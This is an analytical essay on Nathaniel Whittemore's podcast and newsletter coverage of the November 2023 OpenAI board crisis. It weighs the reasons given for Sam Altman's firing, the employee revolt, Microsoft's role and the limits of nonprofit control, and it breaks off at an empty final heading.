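# Nathaniel Whittemore's coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

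## The five days at OpenAI and Whittemore's episodes on them

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, after almost all the staff had threatened to quit, Altman had his job back and three of the four directors who had fired him had lost their seats. The crisis was an early public test of whether a nonprofit board can govern a company that builds advanced AI. Nathaniel Whittemore covered it day by day on his daily AI news podcast, The AI Breakdown (later renamed The AI Daily Brief), and in its newsletter.

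Whittemore, known on air as NLW, also hosted The Breakdown, a daily cryptocurrency show. Demetri Kofinas, who hosts the podcast Hidden Forces, described it as the world's biggest daily crypto podcast in the notes to *What Happened at OpenAI & Why It Matters*, an interview from the week of the crisis. Whittemore's AI show already covered OpenAI often. In the two weeks before the firing, he named the company in five episode titles, the last of them "OpenAI's AGI Committee", on 15 November.

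### How a charity came to run OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations could not cover the cost of training large AI models, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. By 2023 the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled a company that controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the business that built and sold ChatGPT. A holding company owned by employees and investors owned most of OpenAI Global. Microsoft, which had invested about $10 billion in cash and computing credits, owned a minority stake.

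None of these owners could vote for the charity's directors. Under this arrangement, called nonprofit control, the charity's board governed the company that made and sold the products. In October 2023 investors valued the business at about $80 billion. The board's six members had no duty to maximise its profits and could dismiss its chief executive.

Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). Of the other three, Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, and Tasha McCauley was an entrepreneur. Three more directors (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) had left earlier in 2023, and nobody had replaced them.

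Those departures mattered because OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. A majority of the six-member board was four, and there were only four directors besides Altman and Brockman, so a single refusal would have stopped the firing.

### The crisis and the episodes

Whittemore normally released one episode a day. The podcast directory Podm8 lists two for 17 November, one about a delay to Google's Gemini model and one about Sam Altman's firing. He then covered only OpenAI, through the weekend, until Altman was back.

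| Date | Main events at OpenAI | Whittemore's episode |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 17 Nov | Around noon Pacific time the board fires Altman and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigns within hours and three researchers follow. | "BREAKING: Sam Altman FIRED from OpenAI" |
| Sat 18 Nov | Investors press for Altman's return. The Verge reports that the board is discussing it. | "What REALLY Happened at OpenAI?" |
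| Sun 19 Nov | Altman and Brockman negotiate at OpenAI's headquarters. The board instead hires Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. | "Sam Altman and Greg Brockman COMING BACK to OpenAI?!" |
| Mon 20 Nov | Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman a new research team. More than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to leave, Sutskever among them. | "Latest OpenAI Drama: Altman/Brockman to Microsoft, Board Hires Former Twitch CEO; Employees Rebel" |
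| Tue 21 Nov | News spreads that the board had approached its rival Anthropic about a merger. Late in the evening, California time, the two sides reach a deal. | "OpenAI Board Asked Anthropic For Merger" |
| Wed 22 Nov | Altman is chief executive again, under a new board. | "IT'S OVER! Sam Altman BACK as CEO of OpenAI" |

Little information was available on the Friday. Altman had learned of his removal on a video call five or ten minutes before the public announcement, and Microsoft had barely more notice. The board's public statement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and gave no examples. Its fuller reasons came out piecemeal over the following months and years, so anyone who recorded an episode that evening had to guess at them.

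The Sunday episode shows a different hazard of daily coverage, that the news can change the same day. Its title suggested that Altman and Brockman were returning, with a question mark and an exclamation mark to show doubt. This was reasonable because, according to The Verge, the board had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, though it had then let a deadline pass. Later that day, the directors appointed Shear, and Altman's return came three days later.

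Whittemore set out the terms of the final deal in The AI Daily Brief's *IT'S OVER! Sam Altman is BACK as CEO of OpenAI* (2023), his newsletter of 22 November. The initial board had three members: Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the old board. It planned to expand to nine. Whittemore stressed that Altman had also made concessions. Altman would not sit on the board at first, which had "apparently been a big sticking point". He accepted D'Angelo, though he had wanted everyone who fired him gone, and he agreed to an internal investigation of the conduct that had led to the firing. Whittemore gave Shear much of the credit for the settlement. The newsletter reads as an account of a compromise and is more measured than its headline suggests.

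### From speculation to "palace coup"

Whittemore quickly became more definite in how he described the story. In his show notes, he said on the first day that he was speculating, but by the third day he was calling it "Act 3 of the Dumbest Palace Coup Ever". In his newsletter of 21 November, The AI Daily Brief's *OpenAI Board Asked Anthropic for Merger* (2023), he called it a "Shakespearean drama" and promised readers "the complete OpenAI saga".

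A palace coup is a seizure of power by people inside the ruler's own court, and parts of the comparison fit. The four directors acted in secret, and one of them, Sutskever, was Altman's chief scientist and co-founder. But a coup is illegitimate, and this board had the power to dismiss its chief executive, as boards ordinarily do. OpenAI's directors also answered to a charity's mission, not to shareholders. Sutskever made a similar point to staff that day when he rejected the suggestion that the firing was a hostile takeover. "Dumbest" is a separate charge, about competence, and there was more to support it by Sunday, when the directors were discussing Altman's return after firing him and still hadn't told the public what he had done.

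Like Whittemore, other outlets used the word "coup". The New York Times' The Daily titled its episode on Altman's return *Inside the Coup at OpenAI*. A week later, the Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) described a "surprise coup" and compared events to the television satire *Silicon Valley*. Owen's *The OpenAI-Sam Altman drama* (2023) used the word "psychodrama". Scorn for the directors was common too. An editorial in *Wild Times at OpenAI, Do Generative AI and Politics Mix?*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, granted that board oversight of a chief executive is normally good governance, but accused the old board of nearly destroying a great deal of value "for no apparent reason".

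So Whittemore's framing was close to the middle of press opinion that week, though more forceful. But telling the story as court intrigue drew attention to who was winning and away from whether the directors had a good reason to act, which was easy to overlook because they kept quiet.

### The interview on Hidden Forces

On Monday 20 November, Whittemore joined Kofinas for a live question-and-answer session. Altman was apparently going to Microsoft, and OpenAI's staff were in revolt. Kofinas held the session for paying members of Hidden Forces, his finance and current-affairs podcast, opened it to newsletter subscribers, and released it as episode 339. It is the only known time during the crisis that Whittemore answered someone else's questions.

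In his notes to Hidden Forces, Kofinas wrote that he and Whittemore discussed what anyone knew about the reasons for the firing, why people were calling it a "coup", and who the factions were. They also discussed how far the dispute was between AI safety and accelerationism, what Microsoft stood to gain, and what might follow for the other companies building large models. The notes don't include Whittemore's answers. Kofinas also mistakenly called Microsoft OpenAI's "largest shareholder". Microsoft was the biggest outside investor, but it held a minority stake in a subsidiary and had no seat on the board that did the firing.

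The names of these factions were new to most people outside the technology industry. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes the risk of an AI catastrophe. Accelerationism is the view that people should develop AI as fast as they can. Its adherents online call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism".

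Commentators drew the line between EA and e/acc in ways that suited their own arguments. *Narrative tug of war*, an essay published that month in the technology newsletter Not Boring, describes the dispute as the latest round of an old quarrel between people who favour growth and people who oppose it. That description is generous to the accelerationists, because a person can want one dangerous technology to advance more slowly and still want the economy to grow. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White dismissed both philosophies as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's usual impulses. Whittemore called Toner "EA-aligned" in his newsletter of 22 November without explaining the label, presumably because he thought his readers knew it by then.

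### How he worked

The two newsletter issues are the best evidence of Whittemore's method. In a format he called the First Five, he counted down five news stories to the biggest, giving each a few sentences of summary and a post from X (formerly Twitter). On 21 November he ranked the Anthropic approach first, above a story about Meta breaking up its Responsible AI team, which he thought had gone unnoticed while "everyone was distracted". The next day he dropped the countdown and devoted the whole issue to Altman's return.

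Neither issue contains an interview or a document that Whittemore obtained himself. He took his facts from the press, generally without naming the outlet, which left readers without a source to check. He said, for example, that "the reporting was focused on" Toner's relations with Altman and that "journalists are digging up more craziness". He hedged some claims, saying that the board "apparently" approached Anthropic and that "it appears" Shear was instrumental in the settlement. When OpenAI went quiet on the Tuesday, he asked whether lawyers and communications staff had finally stepped in.

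Much of the opinion in the two issues comes from the posts. For the Anthropic story Whittemore chose one, from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who marvelled at "the sheer amount of crap they managed to pull in 48 hours". The issue of 22 November has six posts with a wider range of views. A pseudonymous poster called roon argued that it was right to try to remove a director who would accept the company's destruction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, by contrast praised Shear for bringing Altman back while getting him to accept scrutiny of behaviour that Marcus said people had legitimately seen as potentially improper. Whittemore compared the reactions to the tension between Toner and Altman to a Rorschach test, a fair description that commits him to neither side.

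None of the posts in either issue is from a director who voted for the firing. They do include posts from OpenAI's official account and from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who welcomed the new board. A daily account built from press reports and X gives more space to people who speak publicly, and Altman's supporters did most of the talking during those five days.

### What survives of the coverage

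Whittemore made most of his comments on the crisis aloud, and no transcript of the six episodes has been found. His show had a YouTube channel, where recordings may remain. The written record consists of the titles, the show notes and the two newsletters. The archive of The AI Daily Brief has no issue between 16 and 21 November, so the only written sources for the first four days of the crisis are titles and notes. The gap is probably not significant, because the newsletter came out irregularly and had also skipped the days from 9 to 13 November.

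A second list at Podm8 covers the days after Altman's return. On 23 November Whittemore moved on to a video model from Stability AI. The next day he returned to the crisis with The AI Breakdown's *The Winners and Losers Following the OpenAI Power Struggle*, and wrote in the show notes that "no one comes out better". That is the closest thing to an overall verdict in his own words. The episode runs for twelve minutes, but the notes are only two sentences long and don't include anything he said about how the old board, Altman or Microsoft had each lost.

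On 25 November, in The AI Daily Brief's *Self-Regulation vs. More Regulation* (2023), he instead read out two opinion articles from The Hill, one for industry self-regulation and one against. The podcast app Metacast offers a transcript of that episode, but most of the words in it will be other people's. After an episode on AI agents on 26 November, he turned on the 27th to Q*, an OpenAI research project that rumours had linked to the firing. On 2 December, in The AI Breakdown's *The Fight for AI's Soul Following OpenAI's Leadership Battle*, he read from three more opinion pieces, including one in The Information that urged OpenAI to return to its nonprofit roots. He thought that case worth his listeners' time, but reading an article aloud is poor evidence of agreeing with it.

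The same caution applies to what the two short newsletters leave out, since a point missing from them may have taken up half an episode. Whittemore may have defended the directors on air, or withdrawn an early guess about their motives, without this appearing in the show notes.

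## Why the board fired Altman: safety, candour and the effective altruist directors

The only reason OpenAI's board gave in its announcement for firing Altman was that his lack of candour had hindered the directors in doing their job. The Effective Altruism Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* reproduced the announcement and pointed out that two of the four remaining directors, Toner and McCauley, had ties to the movement. So two explanations were available almost immediately: Altman may have misled the directors, or some of them may have wanted him out because of their beliefs about AI. Whittemore drew on both during the week and took up a third, the Q* project, afterwards.

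### Whittemore's changing explanation

In the notes to his Friday episode, Whittemore wrote of failures of communication. That was close to the board's wording but milder, since communication can fail without anyone being dishonest. By Saturday he was using the words "betrayal" and "ambition". Brockman had meanwhile posted a timeline on X, in which he said that Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday evening to arrange a call, then told him during the call that he was fired. The timeline gave some support to "betrayal", though it came from the losing side, and there was less evidence for "ambition".

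The first explanation held up better. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the firing resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from malfeasance or the company's financial, safety or security practices. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* covered both his memo and the directors' links to effective altruism, so by Monday people following the story had material for both explanations.

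On 21 November, The New York Times reported a quarrel between Altman and Toner. Whittemore summarised the report in The AI Daily Brief the next morning. He wrote that Toner had published research that "ragged on OpenAI and lauded chief competitor Anthropic", and that Altman was frustrated enough to want her off the board. He did not say that this was why the directors fired Altman.

Neither of Whittemore's two newsletters from that week mentions Sutskever. This is surprising, because Sutskever had told Altman of his firing and then, on Monday, posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions. Whittemore almost certainly mentioned him in his six episodes about the crisis, but it is unknown what he thought of Sutskever's reversal.

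### Toner's paper and the attempt to remove her

The research was *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner and two co-authors published in October 2023 through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It is about costly signals, meaning promises or actions that would leave the sender worse off if it failed to follow through. Such signals help outsiders judge whether a government or company means what it says about AI.

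One of the paper's case studies compares AI companies. It treats the long document OpenAI published on the risks of its GPT-4 model as a signal of commitment to safety, but argues that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed that signal and pushed competitors to hurry. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar, giving up a possible head start. "Ragged on" fairly describes how this would have read to an OpenAI executive, but not the paper as a whole, which is mostly about other things.

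Altman told Toner that she had harmed the company while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating it. His complaint was reasonable, since few companies would be happy for a director to publish an article praising a competitor as more restrained than they were. Toner told the board she wished she had phrased some of it better. Sutskever sided with Altman on this. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn evidence in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he thought the article close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported removing her.

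Altman's response to the paper mattered more than the paper itself. He began calling directors individually about replacing Toner. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a reprint of a New York Times reconstruction from December 2023, reports that he told other directors McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When they asked McCauley, she said this was absolutely false. An OpenAI spokeswoman said Altman remembered the conversations differently, and someone familiar with his thinking told The New Yorker that he had been ham-fisted but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

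A false report about McCauley would have been serious because of the board's voting rules. Removing Toner took four votes, the same as removing Altman, and Altman and Brockman accounted for two. If Sutskever and McCauley had joined them, Toner would have been removed. With a replacement friendly to Altman in her seat, at most three directors would have been willing to fire him, one short of a majority. The directors therefore had a reason to move quickly that was unrelated to the danger of any AI model.

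Whittemore's newsletter covers only the first half of this story, because the claim about McCauley came out more than two weeks after he wrote. On the evidence he had, the quarrel looked like Altman's annoyance at a disloyal article, but the later evidence makes it look more like an example of what the board was complaining about.

### The case the directors had against Altman

Toner gave her fullest public account on The TED AI Show, a podcast, on 28 May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld information and misrepresented what was happening at the company, "in some cases outright lying to the board". *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes this passage before going through her claims one at a time. The AI newsletter Transformer highlighted several of her examples, including that Altman had not told the board ChatGPT was about to launch, and its members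 learned of it on Twitter. She said he had also not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, and had lied to other directors while trying to push her out.

More details came in 2025 from *The Optimist*, a book about Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of Hagey's reporting in The Batch, lists several of the incidents:

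- In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved one.
- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board.
- The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the Startup Fund, which held $175 million. He said he did not benefit from it.

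Hagey also reported that Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go before the safety committee. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who had said no such thing.

The directors received this last story as part of a larger file. Murati had told individual directors about her doubts, and Sutskever testified that he wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, using screenshots mostly or entirely from Murati. He opened it by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Asked what he had thought the board should do, he answered, "Termination." He had been considering it for at least a year. He did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

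Sutskever and Murati had earlier played down their roles. When The New York Times reported in March 2024 that both had raised concerns, Sutskever's lawyer said it was categorically false that he had approached the board. Murati wrote that she had never gone to the directors with feedback, that they had come to her, and that Altman already knew everything she told them. These statements are consistent with the deposition if the directors asked for the information, but they gave readers in 2024 little idea of how much evidence the two had supplied.

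None of the incidents is dramatic on its own. Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman with Ronan Farrow for The New Yorker, says on Offline's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* that the firing remains mysterious because "it wasn't one thing" but an accumulation of small details, in which people felt that Altman told contradictory stories to different groups. This also helps to explain the board's silence. A list of disputed conversations would have been hard to fit into a press release and would have exposed Murati, whom the board had just put in charge.

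There are good objections to the file. Some of Sutskever's material was second-hand, passed on by Murati, and he had not checked it with the people concerned. He testified that the experience convinced him that first-hand knowledge is important. The directors never put the accusations to Altman before they voted. Some incidents also have innocent explanations. In a reply in The Economist, the new directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers described ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Nobody at OpenAI expected it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history, so the failure to brief the board looks worse in hindsight than it would have at the time.

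Still, an outside account gives the directors some support. In *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, describes taking his safety worries to a director in 2022. The director hadn't tried the model, and Labenz urged the board to do so. Directors who hadn't used their company's most important product could have asked for access, so the story partly counts against them, but it also suggests that little information reached them unless they asked for it.

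### Whittemore's response in 2024

Whittemore returned to the subject when Toner spoke out, in *What Actually Matters with the Latest OpenAI Controversy*. The episode's notes are undated, but he must have released it on 28 or 29 May 2024, because he mentions Toner's comments and the safety committee that OpenAI announced on 28 May, and the episode was the newest in Apple's listing for The Breakdown Network's *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)* on 29 May.

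His argument is harder to determine. In the notes he wrote that Toner's remarks were "fueling the fire" and promised updates on leadership changes, the committee and the broader implications for the industry, but he did not say whether he believed her. The title suggests that he thought people were arguing about the wrong thing, though it would fit an episode that took Toner's charges seriously as well as one that dismissed them.

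Sutskever had left OpenAI two weeks earlier, as had Jan Leike, who ran its long-term safety team with him and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. A few episodes before, in "The Big Shift in AI Safety Discourse", Whittemore had read out and discussed a Bloomberg opinion column that declared AI safety dead. He was clearly interested in whether the safety movement had lost influence, but this does not show what he thought of Toner. He could not have weighed her account against Sutskever's memo, which was still private.

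### Safety or honesty

During the crisis, many well-informed people thought the dispute was about safety. The programmer Willison (2023) recommended Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's reporting in The Atlantic, which he thought strongly supported the theory that the firing came from deep disagreements at OpenAI over whether to move fast commercially or research cautiously. Those disagreements were real. Sutskever led a team working on how to control future superhuman AI, and he told staff on the day of the firing that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

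But the people who fired Altman, and those who examined the decision, have consistently denied that a safety dispute caused it. Shear, the board's new chief executive, wrote on 20 November that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Toner wrote on 29 November that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not been trying to slow its work.

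The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, came to a similar view, according to a summary the company published in March 2024. After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, the firm found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in its relationship with Altman and a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the old board had the discretion to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

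OpenAI's leaders later cited the finding as if it had cleared Altman, which is too generous to him. The finding was a loss of trust, which the directors had already alleged, and the published summary does not state whether he deceived them. Critics have objected that WilmerHale produced no written report. Outsiders have only OpenAI's own summary, so they cannot see how WilmerHale weighed the GPT-4 approvals or the Startup Fund. Toner and McCauley responded at the time that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

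Later sworn evidence is more useful, and it also suggests that the issue was Altman's honesty. Sutskever's deposition is especially credible because he had little to gain from it. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and assumed the company was paying his lawyers. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, he testified that he had spent about a year compiling notes on his concerns about Altman's honesty, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman Under Fire in Elon Musk OpenAI Trial*.

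Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that Altman had to answer such claims himself in May. Asked whether he was trustworthy, he replied "I think so", according to The New York Times podcast The Daily. This exchange is weaker evidence, because Musk's lawyers were trying to discredit a witness and their questions don't show that Altman lied to the board on any given occasion.

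The direct cause was the board's doubts about Altman's honesty, but those doubts were partly about safety. Two of the incidents in Hagey's account, and the GPT-4 Turbo story, concern whether OpenAI had followed its own safety procedures. A director might think GPT-4 safe and still conclude that the board could not protect the public from a later, more dangerous model if its chief executive gave it unreliable information about safety checks. This reading fits both WilmerHale's finding and Toner's account, which otherwise seem to conflict.

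In November 2023 Whittemore could have inferred from the board's statement, Lightcap's memo and Shear's post that the dispute was about trust rather than safety. His Friday phrase about communication was consistent with this. He could not have known what Altman was alleged to have lied about, because the directors would not say.

### Did effective altruism drive the votes?

Blaming effective altruism was popular from the start. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, opened by recalling the collapse in November 2022 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another startup run by a man named Sam. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's best-known donor, and a jury had convicted him of fraud weeks before Altman's firing. The parallel is weak, since nobody had accused OpenAI's directors of stealing, but it shows how low the movement's reputation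 was.

The argument about effective altruism has a serious version. The firing would have failed without the votes of Toner and McCauley. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement, and McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures in the UK, a charity that housed several of its projects. People who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe have more reason than most to worry about a chief executive who is careless with the truth about safety checks, and they may also be readier to accept heavy damage to the company.

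The vote to remove Altman also needed D'Angelo and Sutskever. D'Angelo was a technology executive with no role in effective altruism comparable to Toner's or McCauley's. Sutskever cared a great deal about the risks of AI, but he was a co-founder who had sided with Altman over Toner's paper, and his memo concerned Altman's treatment of colleagues. Much of the evidence came from him and Murati, neither of whom held a position in the movement, which is hard to explain if effective altruism drove the decision.

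Some observers have suggested that effective altruism influenced Sutskever less directly. The Wall Street Journal reported that two days before the firing, OpenAI executives were worrying on Slack about the press portraying them as "a bunch of effective altruists", and that one wanted the company to "uplevel" its "independence". Sutskever was in the channel. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI facts from a weekend*, a widely read summary of what was known by 20 November, argued that this exchange turned Sutskever against Altman because he saw colleagues planning to get rid of people with ties to the movement. Sutskever's deposition has since weakened that argument, since he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, though the Slack exchange may have affected the timing.

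Sutskever's reversal on the Monday is easier to explain without ideology. By then nearly all of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman's wife had pleaded with Sutskever in tears. In his public apology he regretted the harm to OpenAI, but he did not withdraw what he had written about Altman. Under oath two years later, he still described it as his view at the time.

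Whittemore accurately called Toner "EA-aligned", but he told his newsletter readers nothing else about her. The label appeared in a sentence about research that criticised OpenAI, which encouraged readers to connect the two. The board's membership was public, and so were Sutskever's and D'Angelo's votes with her. Whittemore could have pointed out that supporters of effective altruism made up only half of the majority, and he may well have done so on air.

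### Q*

On 22 November, after the deal for Altman's return, Reuters reported another possible reason for the firing. Its sources said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board beforehand to warn of a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. The sources also connected the affair to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could solve mathematical problems at a schoolchild's level. Language models at the time were unreliable at arithmetic, and some researchers saw dependable mathematics as a step towards general reasoning. Reuters had not seen the letter, and described it as one item on a longer list of the board's grievances.

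The Verge published a denial the same day. Its source said that the board had never received such a letter and that the research had played no part in the firing.

Whittemore took up the story on 27 November in an episode called "Q*: Was This New Advance the Reason for Sam Altman's Firing?" The claim had already been denied by then, so a question was the right form for the title. It was also a good way to attract listeners to an explanation that already looked doubtful. It isn't known how he answered it. Toner's statement that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI down appeared two days later, too late for the episode.

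The rumour was plausible partly because it fitted the board's accusation. If the directors had heard about a breakthrough from worried researchers and not from Altman, that would have been another failure of candour. But no director has said this happened. Toner denied in 2025 that Q* was behind the firing, and Sutskever, the director best placed to understand the research, attributed his vote to Altman's conduct. Q* was a real project, which Reuters later traced to work that OpenAI code-named Strawberry. In September 2024 the company released the result as o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering.

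## Microsoft, the employees and the limits of nonprofit control

The old board kept its legal power to choose OpenAI's chief executive throughout the crisis. It agreed to reinstate Altman after five days because the staff were free to leave, Microsoft had offered to hire them, and the investors, who had no vote, all wanted him back.

### The directors look for allies

Investors spent Saturday 18 November trying to get Altman reinstated while he discussed starting a new AI venture, according to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. Brockman later told the podcast publisher Farnam Street that he and others designed this venture, a backup company called "Phoenix", at Altman's house the morning after the firing. On Sunday the hedge fund Third Point, which had a large holding in Microsoft, complained of "stunningly poor governance" by OpenAI's board.

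The directors of an ordinary company usually consult the biggest shareholders before they dismiss a chief executive, because shareholders can vote them out. OpenAI's directors did not need to, and they gave Microsoft almost no notice. Nonprofit control was meant to give them that independence, but it also left the four directors without a powerful ally when their decision came under attack.

The directors did talk to one possible ally that weekend, Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded in 2021. The two companies discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever said in his 2025 deposition that he had been very unhappy about the idea, that other directors were more supportive, and that it went no further after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had made contact first. Axios reported that the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit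 also confirmed that the companies had met to discuss a merger.

Whittemore stated the merger approach as fact in his 21 November headline but hedged it in the text. Later testimony supports everything he reported except, possibly, who asked whom. His word "craziness" fairly describes the timing, since a merger would have needed the cooperation of Microsoft and of a workforce close to revolt.

But merging with Anthropic was a less strange idea for a charity than for a business. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Anthropic had not met that condition, but directors who answered to the charter had a reason no investor would have shared to consider a merger. Whittemore's short item in The AI Daily Brief doesn't mention this.

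### Shear's appointment

By Sunday evening the talks with Altman had failed. He wanted a new board and governance structure, and the directors refused, according to GZERO Media. They appointed Emmett Shear as their second interim chief executive in three days. Murati, the first, was by then trying to bring Altman back.

Shear promised staff that he would hire an independent investigator to report on the firing within 30 days. Bloomberg reported that he also told people close to the board he would not stay unless the directors documented their reasons. This was a bad sign for the directors, because even the man they had just hired wanted better evidence than they had given him.

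Whittemore was right to give Shear much of the credit for the settlement, because the investigation Shear had proposed became one of the terms of Altman's return. That let the directors say that somebody would look into their complaints.

### Microsoft's offer

Around midnight in California, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead "a new advanced AI research team". In the same post, which Fortune (2023) quoted, he said Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI. The two promises protected Microsoft whatever happened. It already had a licence to OpenAI's models and ran them in its own data centres, so if OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would keep the technology and could hire the people who built it.

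Neither Altman nor Brockman ever took up the job at Microsoft, though much of the coverage treated the move as complete. The Marketing AI Institute wrote that Microsoft had "acquired" the two men, and Whittemore's title for the day began "Altman/Brockman to Microsoft". Nadella said in interviews that Monday that he would be content to work with Altman at either company. The offer mattered mainly because it made leaving OpenAI safe, since anyone who resigned could expect to continue the same work under the same boss, with plenty of computing power.

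In their Hidden Forces interview that day, Kofinas and Whittemore discussed what Microsoft stood to gain, but it isn't known whether Whittemore thought Microsoft would do better by absorbing OpenAI's staff or by helping Altman return. Absorbing the staff would have meant taking on hundreds of highly paid people, attracting the attention of competition regulators and wrecking a company in which Microsoft had invested billions.

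### The letter and the share sale

OpenAI's employees began signing an open letter to the board in the early hours of Monday, 20 November. By the end of the day, more than 700 of about 770 had signed, or over 90%. The Columbia Journalism Review also put the total above 700 within three days. The signatories said the directors had jeopardised OpenAI's work and were not competent to oversee it. They threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

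The directors had no good answer to this. Most of OpenAI's value was in its staff's skills, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The board could have kept the offices, the brand and the model files, but almost nobody to run them. The signatories also wrote in their letter that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something similar. This is a defensible reading of a charity's duties, because a charity exists to serve its purpose and not to preserve its subsidiary. But it was disastrous for the staff to hear it when the directors wouldn't say what Altman had done.

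The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of up to $1 billion of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and GZERO Media reported that the sale was now in doubt. Divided evenly, $1 billion would have been about $1.3 million per employee, although holdings were far from equal. The sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, whether or not the board was right about him.

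Money probably doesn't explain all of the signatures. Many of the staff admired Altman, and they had good reason to be angry at a board that had given them no explanation. Toner said in 2024 that employees had been led to believe that the only alternative to Altman's immediate return was the destruction of the company, and that some feared retaliation if they did not support him. An anonymous letter that appeared on GitHub that week accused Altman and Brockman of "deceit and manipulation", but nobody has established who wrote it, and Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported that the board never received it.

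Whittemore summed up the staff's response in his Monday title as "Employees Rebel". Neither of his newsletters mentions the share sale, so readers relying on them would not have known that the employees had a financial interest in the outcome. Willison (2023) was harsher about the staff in *I’m on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board*, where he thought their readiness to work for Microsoft damaged the idea of OpenAI as "plucky independents" keeping AI out of corporate hands.

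### The terms of return

The settlement gave the staff most of what they had demanded. Altman and Brockman came back, and the letter had suggested Taylor, the new chair, as a director. The old board still got the concessions that Whittemore listed, including the investigation, and Altman and Brockman both gave up their board seats. Whittemore called the five days a "stalemate" in The AI Daily Brief on 22 November. The word understates the board's defeat, but it reflects that any deal needed the directors' signatures, which they used to win concessions.

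Most of the concessions did not last. In March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors.

Microsoft helped to defeat the charity's board but gained less control over OpenAI than many expected. On the day of the deal, Fortune (2023) predicted that Microsoft would gain "much more of a foothold" in OpenAI's decisions, citing a report in The Verge that it wanted a seat on the enlarged board. A week later, *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023) relayed reports that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would have one. OpenAI announced the same day that Microsoft would have an observer without a vote, as *OpenAI adds Microsoft as non-voting member* (Brownell, 2023) reported. Microsoft gave up that position in July 2024, probably to escape regulators' scrutiny, according to the business newsletter Stratechery.

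### What Whittemore concluded about nonprofit control

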